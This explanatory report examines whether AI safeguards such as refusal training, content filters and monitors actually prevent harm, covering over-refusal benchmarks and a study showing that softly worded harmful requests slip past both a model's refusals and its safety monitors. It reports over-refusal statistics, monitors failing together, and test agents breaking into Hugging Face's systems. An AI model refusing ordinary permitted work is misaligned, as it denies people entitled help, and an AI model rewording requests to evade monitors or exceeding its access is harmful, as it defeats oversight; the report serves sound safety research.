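# Verifying that general-purpose AI systems prevent harm

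## What it means to say that a safeguard prevents harm

A general-purpose AI system is an AI model, together with the product around it, that can do many kinds of tasks. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude can draft letters, write computer code and summarise medical papers, and some versions also carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that at least 700 million people use the leading systems every week (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026).

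General-purpose AI systems can cause harm in several ways. A person may deliberately misuse one, for instance to write malicious software or make fake intimate images of someone. A system may accidentally give a patient bad medical advice. Conversations with a system may also hurt the user. For example, a small share of people who use AI companions, chatbots that simulate a personal relationship, show signs of growing loneliness. An AI agent, a system that takes actions instead of only answering, may do things that nobody authorised. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that agents it was testing had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models (Common Dreams, *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'*).

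Developers use several kinds of safeguards. Refusal training teaches a model to decline harmful requests or to answer only their safe part. A content filter is a separate classifier that checks a model's inputs or outputs and can block them. Some developers also watch for suspicious use and close the accounts behind it. Developers commonly sandbox agents, which cuts them off from parts of the outside world, and in risky settings they may require a human to approve each decision. Developers often mention red-teaming and safety evaluations alongside these safeguards. In red-teaming, authorised testers try to make a system fail. Safety evaluations test what a model can do or how well its safeguards work. Both produce information, which prevents harm only if someone acts on it.

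Harm is injury or loss that someone suffers, whether to body, mind, money or rights. Bengio and colleagues distinguish it from a hazard, which is an event or activity that could cause harm, and from risk, which combines the probability of a harm with its severity. For example, a chatbot's answer that explains how to make a poison is a hazard, which may later lead to harm. They define a safeguard as "a protective measure intended to prevent an AI system from causing harm". Because this definition depends on what a measure is intended to do, a measure can meet it without preventing any harm.

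### How AI systems come to cause harm

The AI Incident Database is a public collection of more than 1,200 reported harms and near misses involving AI and other algorithms. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) uses it to study how such cases unfold. Hoffmann counts a case as AI harm only if a series of events, called a chain of harm, links the system's behaviour directly to the damage. The paper identifies six mechanisms in these chains, three intentional and three unintentional.

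| Mechanism | What happens | A case from the database |
|---|---|---|
| Harm by design | The developer builds the system for a harmful purpose | Apps that make sexual images of real people without their consent |
| AI misuse | A user does harm with the system against the developer's intentions | State-sponsored hackers used ChatGPT for phishing |
| Attack on an AI system | Someone exploits a weakness in the system | Users got round ChatGPT's guardrails soon after its release |
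| AI failure | The system errs, breaks down or gives biased results | Faulty software in Arkansas miscalculated home-care hours for disabled people |
| Failure of human oversight | People who should catch the system's errors do not | Reviewers accepted flawed accusations of cheating in English tests |
| Integration harm | The system works as intended in a setting that does not suit it | A scheduling tool at Starbucks left staff with unpredictable hours |

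A refusal by the model can interrupt misuse, and it can also interrupt an attack that fails to bypass it. It doesn't help when the model answers a legitimate request wrongly, or when an app's developer wants the harmful output. Refusals therefore leave many harms unaddressed. In a random sample of 200 incidents, Hoffmann linked 89 to AI failures, more than to any other mechanism. In another 48, there was too little information to tell whether someone had misused an existing system or built one to do harm. These counts don't measure how often harm occurs, because the database of incidents relies on journalists, who favour striking stories, and misses damage that builds up slowly. Many of the systems in it are also not general-purpose.

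### Four claims that sound alike

"Our model has safeguards against misuse" can mean that a safeguard exists, that it works on its test, that it still works under attack, or that it reduces harm. People often present evidence for one of these claims as if it proved another.

A safeguard's existence is the easiest thing to show, but it can be worth very little. One of Hoffmann's cases concerns ETS, an organisation that ran an English test for people who wanted British visas. ETS used voice-recognition software to catch candidates who had sent someone else in their place, and throughout, it required two members of staff to agree before it declared a result invalid. Over three years the software flagged 97% of recordings, which should have made anyone suspicious of it. The reviewers still declared more than half of the flagged tests invalid, and the UK government cancelled visas and began deportations.

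Something similar may be true of company policies. The number of AI companies with risk management frameworks, which set out how a company will handle serious risks, more than doubled in 2025, according to AAP's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*. How well these frameworks work in practice remained uncertain.

A safeguard works on its test if it gives the right result on cases that somebody chose beforehand. Holding under attack is harder, because an attacker chooses the cases, sees what fails and tries again. Bengio and colleagues describe a project that collected from the public more than 60,000 successful attacks on leading models. They also show developers' own figures for one class of attack on models released between May 2024 and August 2025. The success rate fell over that period but was still fairly high at the end.

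The claim that harm is lower because of the safeguard compares the actual world with one that differs only in lacking the safeguard, which nobody can observe directly. A low count of harmful events does not establish the claim, since perhaps nobody tried to cause harm. The four claims also do not form a sequence in which each requires the one before it. For example, a safeguard that any determined expert can beat may still reduce harm a good deal if most of the people who would do the harm are neither determined nor expert.

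### From "the model refuses" to "harm is prevented"

Judging whether a refusal prevents harm requires a threat model, which describes who might cause which harm, by what route and with what resources. "A fraudster with no technical training wants convincing scam letters in a language he does not speak" is specific enough to test, while "Criminals might misuse it" is too vague. For a given threat model, the argument that a refusal prevents harm has five premises.

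1. The model declines the harmful requests on which its developer tests it.
2. Those tests represent real use.
3. The behaviour survives deliberate attack.
4. The refusal denies people something that they could not easily get elsewhere.
5. This changes what happens in the world.

A lock on a front door shows how each premise can fail. A locksmith tries fifty wrong keys, and if one turns, premise 1 is false. If none turns, premise 2 still fails, because the locksmith tested the door locked and the family usually leaves it unlocked. If they start locking it every time, a burglar with the right tools may still open it, and premise 3 fails. If they buy a lock that defeats the tools, the burglar may climb in through the kitchen window, and premise 4 fails. Even if the lock works and the windows are barred, premise 5 is false if the burglar robs the house next door instead, leaving the street with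 as many burglaries as before, or if no burglar was ever going to come.

AI systems have the same gaps. For premise 2, Bengio and colleagues report an experiment in which researchers tuned language models to sound warm and empathetic. The tuned models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors, including giving unsafe medical advice, but they scored about the same on standard tests as more reliable versions, so the scores alone would not have revealed the change.

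Premise 4 depends on what else a person can use, such as a library, a search engine, or an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and whose safeguards are easier to remove. Bengio and colleagues estimated that the leading closed models were less than a year ahead of the leading open-weight ones, so what a closed model refuses to provide today may be available from an open-weight model next year. The relevant measure is uplift, which is how much a system increases a person's ability to cause harm beyond what they could do without it.

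Someone who wants to make a biological weapon needs materials as well as information, and controls on those materials may stop the attack whether or not a chatbot refuses to help. A refusal therefore prevents harm only when nothing else would have stopped the attack.

The argument needs all five premises, so doubts about them compound. Someone who is 90% sure of each premise, given the ones before it, should be about 59% sure of all five (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59). This calculation is too crude because it treats each premise as simply true or false, whereas a refusal that half of all attackers get past may still stop the other half. Harm can also fall by a route that the argument leaves out, for instance when a refused request leads the developer to look at an account and close it. A safeguard may therefore still be useful if a premise is false, but the refusals are no longer a sufficient reason to believe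 that harm is lower.

The argument fits deliberate misuse best. When a distressed person talks to a chatbot, there is usually no attacker, so premise 3 matters less and premise 2 matters more. With an agent, the system itself may get round the safeguard. In September 2026 the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published a brief on the Hugging Face break-in. Hindustan Times' *UN panel raises questions about the way AI models are currently trained* quotes the brief's conclusion that nobody yet knows whether today's safeguards will work on agents that can understand and plan around them.

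A common response to doubts about any one safeguard is to use several, so that if one fails another will hold. How much this helps depends on whether the layers fail independently. If each of three layers lets through one attempt in ten and they fail independently, one attempt in a thousand gets past all three. If they all fail on the same attempts, one in ten still gets through. In the Hugging Face case, according to the passages of the brief that Common Dreams quotes, network isolation, credential handling, monitoring and response all failed at once. The panel took this as a reason to combine layers of safeguards, and it is also a reason not to judge a system by how many layers it has.

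### Verification, assurance and transparency

Verifying a safety claim means checking whether it is true, using evidence that could have counted against it. The claim must be definite. "Our model is safe" doesn't specify a harm, a kind of user or a threshold, so no result could count against it. Even when the claim is definite, if a developer tests a model only on requests it has already trained the model to decline, a clean score is almost certain whether or not the safeguard works on other requests. A result supports a claim only to the extent that the result is more likely if the claim is true than if it is false.

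An assurance is a developer's word that a claim is true. It may well be sincere and correct, but the listener has no way to tell whether it is correct. Transparency, which Bengio and colleagues define for institutions as the degree to which they publicly disclose information, gives the listener more information but does not establish that the claim is true. Many developers now publish a "system card" with each model, which describes how they trained and tested it. A reader learns from it which tests and results the developer reports. To learn whether the claim is true, somebody has to repeat those tests, or devise better ones, on the system that people really use. Verification does not always require public disclosure, since an outside examiner can check a system confidentially.

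An audit, which a company's own staff may carry out, is a formal review of whether an organisation or system conforms to standards, policies or procedures. Audits can mislead because an auditor can confirm that a company followed its procedure without finding out whether the procedure prevents any harm.

Computer scientists also use "verification" in a narrower sense, to mean a mathematical proof that a program has a certain property. Such a proof would be stronger evidence than any test. But existing proofs about AI models assume that conditions in use match those in testing (premise 2). Bengio and colleagues also note that the methods do not yet scale to large models.

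### How much is known about safeguards in real use

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* covers seventeen technical safeguards, from filtering training data to watermarking AI-generated images, and gives strengths and open problems for each. It describes content filters, for example, as very effective at reducing accidental harm and misuse, though some attacks get past them. But it finds limited evidence on how well safeguards work across the many real uses of general-purpose AI systems, or on how well companies' wider risk management practices work.

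It is hard to establish that a safeguard prevents harm, partly because developers hold the relevant facts and differ widely in how much they disclose about their safeguards and monitoring. Incident reporting is also patchy, so researchers often cannot tell how much harm occurs, let alone how much a safeguard prevented. Some methods have also been used much more than others. Nearly all leading models go through adversarial training, which teaches a model to withstand known attacks, but formal proofs and tools that inspect a model's inner workings have seen little use in deployed products. Regulators in aviation and nuclear power can hold a system to a numerical standard of reliability, but nobody can yet give a robust figure for how often an AI system will do a specified harmful thing.

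Bengio and colleagues also caution that finding no risks does not show that the risks are low, since testers with limited access or resources often miss faults. Even an effective safeguard, they add, does not ensure safety by itself, because some developers may not adopt it and others may implement it badly. Thin evidence does not show that a safeguard is ineffective, either. A filter may be stopping a great deal of fraud, but people outside the company would have little means of knowing.

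The survey covers research published before December 2025, and later official statements have been no more confident. When the UN panel released its preliminary report in July 2026, Yoshua Bengio said that science cannot currently guarantee that increasingly capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). Bengio co-chairs the panel and also chaired the *International AI Safety Report*, so his statement does not independently confirm that report's findings.

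## Refusal training, content filters and what refusal rates measure

A developer first trains a language model to predict how a text continues, using a vast collection of documents. After this stage, the model will continue a request for scam letters about as readily as a request for a recipe. The tendency to refuse comes from further training.

### How developers teach a model to refuse

Developers usually start by having people write good responses to many thousands of requests. For a harmful request, the good response is often a refusal. Training then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make similar responses more likely. The model learns patterns from the examples rather than storing a list of forbidden questions, and it applies those patterns to requests that nobody anticipated, sometimes wrongly. For example, a model trained on many refusals of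 questions about killing may decline to explain how to kill a frozen computer program.

Preference training comes next, and it relies on the fact that people find it easier to pick the better of two answers than to write a good one. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) described how Anthropic, the developer of Claude, did this in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. People compared pairs of answers, some for helpfulness and some for harmfulness. A second model, the reward model, learned to predict their choices. A reward model gives each answer a score, *r*, and the usual formula turns the gap between two scores into a probability:

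P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of 2 gives about 88%. The developer then trains the chat model to write answers that score highly. If people preferred refusals over harmful answers, the model learns to refuse harmful requests more often. If they also preferred refusals when a harmless question sounded alarming, the model learns to refuse those questions too.

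Collecting human judgements about harm is slow and exposes people to unpleasant material. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai, Kadavath and colleagues replaced these judgements with a short list of written principles. The model drafts an answer to a harmful request, criticises the draft using one of the principles, and rewrites it. The developer trains the model on the rewritten answers. A model then uses the principles to choose between pairs of answers, and these choices replace human ones in preference training. Outsiders can read the principles, but they still need to test whether the model follows them.

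All of these methods can produce a flat refusal, which is a poor response to many requests. A parent and a poisoner could use the same words to ask which household chemicals are dangerous to mix, so a model that must either comply or refuse has to guess who is asking. In 2025 OpenAI introduced "safe completions", an approach described in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* and used for GPT-5. The training is based more on the content of the answer than on a guess about the user's intent. It penalises unsafe content, more heavily when the potential harm is more serious, and otherwise rewards helpfulness. The model might therefore name the combinations to avoid and explain what to do after an accident, but leave out how to produce the most gas.

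Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes a similar move away from flat refusal. Anthropic consulted ThroughLine, which specialises in online crisis support, on how Claude should respond, rather than simply refuse to engage, when people talk about self-harm. According to the post, when tests turn up harmful outputs, Anthropic can update the reward model or change the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives at the start of a conversation.

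Refusal training changes how likely a model is to refuse rather than giving it a fixed rule, so the same model can decline a request on one attempt and answer it on the next.

### Filters and account-level measures

A content filter protects a model by scoring how likely a text is to be harmful, and the system acts if the score passes a threshold. An input filter reads the user's request, and an output filter reads the model's answer. Some filters, known as probes, instead read the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing a request.

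The developer has to choose the filter's threshold, which is difficult because most users want nothing harmful. If 1,000 of a million requests are harmful, a filter that catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest will flag 900 harmful requests and 9,990 harmless ones, so about eleven of every twelve flagged requests will be harmless. A stricter threshold would catch more of the remaining 100 harmful requests but also flag many more harmless ones.

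This may be one reason a flag does not always lead to a block. Anthropic's filters are versions of Claude instructed or specially trained to detect particular violations, and several can run at once. If one detects a possible attempt to write spam or malware, Anthropic can add instructions to the system prompt to steer the response. It blocks responses entirely only in a narrow set of cases. It also compares digital fingerprints of images that users upload with databases of known child sexual abuse material.

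Anthropic also investigates accounts with repeated violations and may warn the user or close the account. It summarizes individual interactions and looks for misuse across the summaries, because some misuse, such as an automated influence campaign, may look harmless one message at a time. Before Anthropic launched a tool that lets Claude operate a computer, its tests indicated that the tool could help people produce and distribute spam. The company therefore built new detection methods and a way to switch the tool off for accounts that showed signs of misuse. The post gives no figures for how much misuse any of these measures stop, so readers must rely on the company's claim that they work.

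### Refusal rates and over-refusal

The refusal rate is the share of a given set of requests that a model declines. A model can have a high refusal rate on harmful requests without distinguishing them from harmless ones. Suppose Model A refuses everything, while Model B tells the two apart imperfectly, answering some harmful requests and refusing some harmless ones. Model A's refusal rate on harmful requests is 100%, and Model B's is lower.

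| | Refuses | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful requests | A: 100, B: 95 | A: 0, B: 5 |
| 100 harmless requests | A: 100, B: 4 | A: 0, B: 96 |

Model A is useless, but it gets a perfect score on the harmful requests and beats model B. Its uselessness shows only in the bottom row. Declining a request that the model should have answered is called over-refusal, and it can also cause harm. A nurse who cannot get an answer about a lethal dose may make a worse decision, and a user who is constantly refused may switch to a product with weaker safeguards.

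Several tests now measure both kinds of error. Stanford AIMS Lab's *XSTest* page describes one with 450 prompts, which pairs harmless requests that sound dangerous with similar unsafe ones. Scale AI's *Hardening Nemotron at the Model Layer* (2026) gives an example of such a pair, in which a defence agency analyst asks a model to summarise public reporting on a chemical plant accident and then asks how to cause one, supposedly for a training exercise.

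Youden's J combines the two error rates into one number. The statistician William Youden proposed it in 1950 for judging medical tests, and for refusals it is:

J = share of harmful requests refused − share of harmless requests refused

Model A gets 1.00 − 1.00 = 0, the same as a model that answers everything or refuses at random. Model B gets 0.95 − 0.04 = 0.91. A perfect model gets 1, and a model that refuses harmless requests more often than harmful ones gets a negative score. J weights the two error rates equally, which is a strong assumption. Somebody worried about biological weapons would accept many wrong refusals to avoid one harmful answer, unlike somebody running a homework helper.

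### RefusalBench

The benchmark *RefusalBench* (2026) applies this measure to requests about biological research, where the same question can come from a student or from someone planning an attack. It has 47 prompts in each of three tiers: benign, borderline and dual-use (information with both legitimate and dangerous uses). Each model receives every prompt five times. A separate set of clearly dangerous prompts, with 75 trials per model, tests whether the model refuses when it should.

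Nine models on the *RefusalBench* leaderboard refused at least 95% of the clearly dangerous prompts, but their refusal rates on benign prompts ranged from 3% to 91%. A buyer who saw only the first result would have no reason to prefer one model over another. The table's last two columns give J for all nine models, first with the clearly dangerous prompts as the harmful set and then with the dual-use prompts.

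| Model | Benign prompts refused | Dual-use prompts refused | J (clearly dangerous) | J (dual-use) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 3% | 82% | 0.97 | 0.79 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4% | 17% | 0.92 | 0.13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32% | 100% | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 33% | 100% | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33% | 100% | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 57% | 100% | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| GPT-5.5 | 58% | 88% | 0.42 | 0.30 |
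| Claude Opus 4.7 | 77% | 100% | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 91% | 95% | 0.09 | 0.04 |

Kimi K2.6 has the highest overall refusal rate on the leaderboard, at about 95%, and the lowest J of the nine models. Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 both refused essentially all dual-use prompts, but refusals of benign prompts rose from 33% to 77% between the two versions, and J fell by 65%. Tracking only refusals of harmful requests would have missed this change.

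Gemini 3.1 Pro ranks second of the nine models on one version of J and eighth on the other. It refuses clearly dangerous prompts and answers most dual-use ones. Whether that is good calibration or a serious gap depends on whether a model should refuse dual-use questions. That can't be settled by a formula, so someone has to decide which requests count as harmful before a refusal rate can be interpreted.

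There are other reasons not to rely on small differences. A model that refused all 75 clearly dangerous trials could still answer up to about 4% of such prompts (by the statistical rule of three, 3/75), and the uncertainty is larger if the trials repeat a smaller number of prompts. AI models also grade the responses. For Claude Opus 4.8, two of the three original graders were replaced because they were no longer available, and the leaderboard carries a warning against reading too much into comparisons across panels. GPT-5.4 Mini's result also looks odd. It refused 42% of dual-use prompts, but its J of 0.06 implies that it refused only about 10% of the clearly dangerous ones. The two sets may differ in something besides danger, such as wording.

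### What graders count as a refusal

Two graders can report different refusal rates for the same responses. Stanford AIMS Lab's *OR-Bench* page covers 26 models on two sets of prompts, one harmless but sensitive and one toxic. A program grades each response simply by searching for phrases typical of refusals. On the toxic set, a response without such a phrase counts as unsafe.

That rule works for flat refusals but poorly for safe completions. A model that answers only the safe part of a toxic request, without saying it can't help, would get the same score as one that answered in full. Conversely, a model that apologises and then provides the harmful material could count as refusing. As more developers train for partial answers, refusal rates measured this way will be a less reliable indicator of safety.

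A better method is to grade the content of responses. Scale AI's *Fortress* has more than 1,010 prompts on weapons, political violence and terrorism, and crime. Experts wrote a marking scheme for each prompt, and a panel of AI models applies it. Each harmful prompt has a benign counterpart. Scale AI reports risk and over-refusal as separate scores, so readers can decide how to weigh the two errors.

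A refusal rate also depends on the number of attempts. If a model answers a harmful request 5% of the time, its refusal rate over single attempts is 95%. Someone who tries eight times gets at least one answer with probability 1 − 0.95⁸, or about 34%, if the attempts are independent. A tester who counts a request as refused only when all eight attempts fail would therefore report a refusal rate of about 66% for the same model. Many benchmarks send only one message, so they don't test longer conversations. MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* lists the lack of sustained interactions among its limitations.

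### The Artificial Analysis Safety Index

In December 2026 the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis launched an index meant to turn this two-sided measurement into a single public ranking. According to the company's *Toward a safer future* (2026), the index combines five evaluations. Four adapt existing public tests, including *Fortress* and *OR-Bench*, and the company developed the fifth to check whether refusals hold under common attack techniques. Models receive harmful and harmless requests about the same kinds of harm. Their score is a mean of the refusal rate on harmful requests and the compliance rate on harmless ones, with more weight on refusal.

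The index leaves out most dual-use questions, which avoids the dispute over them. It starts with harms that nearly everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use, in four areas: offensive hacking, self-harm, child safety, and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. It omits bias, manipulation and political preference, where the right response is a matter of judgement, and privacy, which depends heavily on context. These choices make the scores easier to defend, but a high score is weak evidence of how a model handles the ambiguous requests on which the models in *RefusalBench* differed most.

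Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' services, where the developers' filters may be running. It tests open-weight models on its own machines, without filters. The reasoning is that a motivated attacker would encounter the models this way, and the comparison is fair for that threat model. A hospital that plans to run an open-weight model behind a good filter would need a different test, because the index measures that model alone.

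Some of the organisations behind the index also have an interest in its results. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* (2026), NVIDIA and Microsoft developed the classification of risks that the index uses, and NVIDIA publishes its own open-weight models, called Nemotron. Scale AI, which created *Fortress*, sells training that it has used to make Nemotron safer. It tested the training on both harmful and legitimate requests because, as its *Scale and NVIDIA Make Open Models Mission-Ready* (2026) puts it, "A model can look safe by refusing everything". Training on requests that resemble the test can also inflate a score, which is partly why *Fortress* keeps some of its prompts private.

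### Whether layers multiply protection

A filter multiplies the protection that refusals give only if the two fail independently, and in practice their failures may partly overlap. For two layers that each miss a share *p* of requests, the share that both miss is:

p² + ρp(1 − p)

Here ρ is the correlation between their failures. With *p* at 10%, the two layers together miss 1% if the correlation is zero, 5.5% if it is 0.5, and 10% if it is 1. In principle, the layers could miss less than 1% if the filter were especially good at catching the requests that the model tends to answer.

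If a model refuses 900 of 1,000 harmful requests and a filter catches the same 900, the filter has prevented nothing, because it misses all 100 requests that the model answers. Its developer can still truthfully report a catch rate of 90%. The useful figure is the catch rate on requests that the model would answer.

Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, took 647 harmful requests from three existing benchmarks and used a language model to write versions of each at three levels of explicitness (indirect, direct and blunt). Other models and two human annotators checked that the purpose of each request stayed the same. Karne sent every version eight times to Gemma-4-31B, an open-weight model from Google, and counted a request as answered if at least one of the eight responses complied.

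The wording of a request strongly affected whether the model answered it. The model answered 12 of the 647 requests in their blunt form, 71 in their direct form and 340 in their indirect form. To test whether the indirect requests were simply milder ones that the model was right to answer, Karne had two AI graders judge the answers as responses to the original request. Of the 344 requests that the model refused in blunt form but answered in a softer form, both graders found a harmful answer to 297.

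Karne then tested seven monitors on the same requests. Four were text filters and three read the model's activations. Each had a threshold at which it flagged 1% of 10,000 ordinary conversations. The table gives the results for the indirect versions. The last column shows how many of the 344 requests were not flagged and got an answer.

| Monitor | Caught, of requests the model refused | Caught, of requests the model answered | Missed, of the 344 |
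|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 26% | 4% | 321 |
| Qwen3Guard | 55% | 26% | 245 |
| WildGuard | 63% | 47% | 177 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 63% | 55% | 153 |
| Linear probe | 67% | 21% | 270 |
| Attention probe | 71% | 22% | 259 |
| Latent Guard | 66% | 24% | 261 |

Every monitor did better on requests that the model would have refused anyway. The problem also occurs with direct wording. Llama Guard 3 flagged 77% of all the direct versions. At that rate, it would have missed about 16 of the 71 that the model answered, but it missed about 46.

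This does not show up in AUROC, a common summary score that gives the probability that a monitor scores a random harmful request higher than a random harmless one. Most of the monitors stayed above 0.85, so they could usually rank the requests correctly. But many of the harmful requests that the model answered scored just below the threshold. Lowering the threshold until the text filters flagged 10% of ordinary conversations narrowed the gap, but the filters still missed more than a third of the 344.

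### Stacking monitors

Combining two monitors helped little. If WildGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard failed independently, they would both miss about 79 of the 344 requests (344 × 177/344 × 153/344). The best of the 21 possible pairs missed 108. That improvement came largely from flagging more conversations overall, because two monitors that each flag 1% of ordinary conversations together flag up to 2%. The best pair flagged 1.8%, and at that rate gpt-oss-safeguard alone missed 116.

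When Karne held the combinations to the same 1% flag rate on ordinary conversations, no pair beat gpt-oss-safeguard alone if a request was flagged whenever either monitor flagged it. Averaging the two monitors' scores beat it for one pair. All seven monitors together missed 184 requests, more than the best monitor missed alone. Fifteen of the 21 pairs missed the same requests more often than they would have if their misses were independent. Nobody was attacking the system in this test, so monitors can miss the same requests even without an adversary looking for a shared weakness.

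These figures do not estimate how much harm gets past a commercial product. The main target was one open-weight model, although the main results also held for a second, Qwen3-32B. All requests were single messages in English, and AI models wrote the softer versions, which may differ from what real users type. The monitors in the main comparison also all judged the request. An output filter could do better, since a harmful answer may be explicit even when the question was not, and an account-level review uses other evidence. Layers that examine different things are more likely to fail independently, but a developer has to measure whether they do.

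### Why the layers fail together, and what retraining costs

Karne's explanation is that the model and the monitors both treat blunt wording as a sign of harm. Inside Gemma, the activity that normally indicates a harmful request weakened as the wording softened, although the purpose had not changed. Something similar happened inside Qwen3Guard. Karne then altered Qwen3Guard's activations as blunter wording would, without changing the text. The share of answered requests that it flagged rose from 26% to 100%, while random changes of the same size had almost no effect. Karne treats this single experiment on one filter as consistent with the explanation, not as proof of it.

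If wording is the problem, training might fix it. Karne retrained the filter Qwen3Guard on 450 of the requests and tested it on the other 197. Before retraining, it caught 24% of the indirect test requests that the model answered. Training on the requests in their original wording raised this to 42%, and training on all three versions raised it to 98%. But the filter had partly learned to treat indirect wording as a sign of harm, and it now flagged 16% of harmless requests with indirect wording, up from 0.6%.

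Adding harmless requests at the same three levels of explicitness brought that figure down to 1.1%, and the filter still caught 89%. However, it wrongly flagged 9% of the harmless *XSTest* prompts, which contain words such as "kill", compared with 0.4% before any retraining. Adding harmless prompts from *OR-Bench*, a test built to expose over-refusal, hardly helped on *XSTest* and wiped out the improvement that retraining had brought on 24 other benchmarks. The *OR-Bench* prompts tend to be worded indirectly, as many attacks are, and the filter apparently learned to treat that style as safe. Karne's final version used harmless requests that contained alarming words at every level of explicitness, and penalized changes to the filter's existing scores on harmless text. It caught 88% of the requests that the model answered and wrongly flagged 4.8% of the *XSTest* prompts, about half the previous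 rate but twelve times that of the original filter.

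## Whether a safety evaluation measures what is claimed

One version of Karne's retrained filter raised far more false alarms on one set of harmless requests than on another, so a developer who published only the lower rate would mislead readers about the filter. In *What Did We Actually Measure?*, Batalis (2026) proposes that readers of any safety evaluation ask what the testers measured and what claims that supports. Batalis, a biochemist, published the essay with the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University.

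In one of the essay's examples, many people can't name the capital of Laos from memory but would pick it out of a list containing London, Paris, Rome and Vientiane. Likewise, a model's high score on a multiple-choice test shows that it can select correct answers, but is weaker evidence that it could produce them unaided. A model that finds errors researchers inserted into published laboratory protocols may or may not be able to help someone work out why a real experiment failed. Batalis doesn't regard this as a criticism of the tests, since a test can be well made and still not support a broader claim.

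### Capabilities, tendencies and safeguards

Treating different kinds of evaluation as interchangeable causes much confusion. A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, usually with safeguards removed. A propensity evaluation tests what a model tends to do when it could behave well or badly. A safeguard evaluation tests how well safeguards keep people from using a model's dangerous capabilities.

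| Evaluation | Example | A claim it can support | A claim it can't support alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Can the model find flaws in software? | The model has this skill | People will do harm with it |
| Tendency | Does an agent exploit a flaw that it comes across? | It rarely does so in situations like these | It would be unable to do so |
| Safeguard | Do harmful requests get past the filter? | The filter stops this kind of attempt | Less harm occurs |

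NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) also lists assessments of a company's safety protocols. These cover the company itself, so they provide only indirect evidence of how its models behave.

A capability evaluation supports a claim of danger more easily than a claim of safety. A model that completes a difficult task once can do that task, but a model that fails may have been given poor instructions, too few attempts or the wrong tools. Developers still use these tests to argue that their models aren't too dangerous to release. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* criticises OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic for usually not explaining why their models' results, which often look strong, indicate safety. Without that explanation, readers can't tell what score would have led the company to conclude that its model was unsafe.

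### Construct, internal and external validity

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the property it is supposed to measure. For instance, tests of biological knowledge are often used to judge whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* notes that these tests arguably leave out important physical bottlenecks. Epoch, a research institute, concluded that the tests don't provide strong evidence that language models can enable amateurs to develop such weapons. The tests do make the danger plausible, and Epoch thought this largely justified Anthropic's decision to adopt stricter precautions. Studies of what people can physically do with a model's help would be more direct evidence.

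Internal validity is the degree to which a result reflects what the testers meant to vary or measure, rather than a flaw in the procedure. For example, the order of the options in a multiple-choice test can affect a model's score. If a model tends to choose the first option on questions it can't answer reliably, and the correct answer comes first in half the questions, its score will overstate its ability. Shuffling the options would lower the score even though the model is the same.

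External validity is the degree to which a result holds outside the test. Anthropic's *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation* advises researchers not to measure a consumer chatbot's risks through the API, the interface that programmers use to reach a model. The chatbot may have different instructions and filters, so its users could get different answers. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of humans losing control of AI, told NPR that it is very difficult to make a test's results informative beyond its specific settings. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford, added that testing whole systems, or several agents together, introduces many more sources of variation than testing a model alone.

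### Anthropic's guidance on safety evaluations

Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations*, published on 13 November 2026, makes recommendations that apply to developers' common claim that a new model is safer than the last one. According to Ryan, in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, Anthropic wrote that such a statement means only that the model scored better on tests somebody built, so the claim can be no sounder than those tests. Anthropic's *Challenges in evaluating AI systems* (2023) had already described many test suites as limited indicators of what models can do or how safe they are.

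Under the 2026 guidance, testers should measure whether a model's responses make harm more or less likely. Refusal rates can be a very poor measure of this. In Anthropic's example, a model that declines every question about suicide has a perfect refusal rate, but it leaves a person who wants to die without support or a way to find human help. Such a refusal may even contribute to the harm the test is about, and Ryan reports that Anthropic counts it as a failure in its own right.

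The test should therefore measure something else, such as whether the response was appropriate, and somebody has to define what counts as appropriate. Anthropic recommends that subject experts decide what a good response contains and which risks are realistic, while measurement specialists decide how to sample and score the responses. For biology and cybersecurity, it favours partial answers, much like OpenAI's safe completions, over flat refusals. Testers should measure both wrongful compliance and over-refusal, and record their settings so that others can repeat the test.

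Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* emphasises another criticism, that single-prompt tests may not reveal how a model behaves in real use. People often get harmful information out of a model by escalating their requests gradually. Ryan quotes Anthropic as saying that a model that handles the first message well may respond inappropriately by the fifth.

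The guidance also warns that evaluations can be dangerous, because testers sometimes switch off safeguards to observe a model's underlying behaviour. After incidents in its own tests, Anthropic paused many evaluations that give models internet access. Making a test safer to run can thus make it less realistic.

### Single messages and whole conversations

Anthropic's own results show how much it can matter whether a model is tested with one message or a conversation. In late 2025, Anthropic published figures on how often Claude responded appropriately when people talked about suicide or self-harm. An appropriate response is compassionate and, where possible, directs the person to a helpline, a professional, or trusted friends or family.

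| Test | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One message with clear risk | 98.6% | 98.7% | 97.2% |
| A whole conversation | 86% | 78% | 56% |
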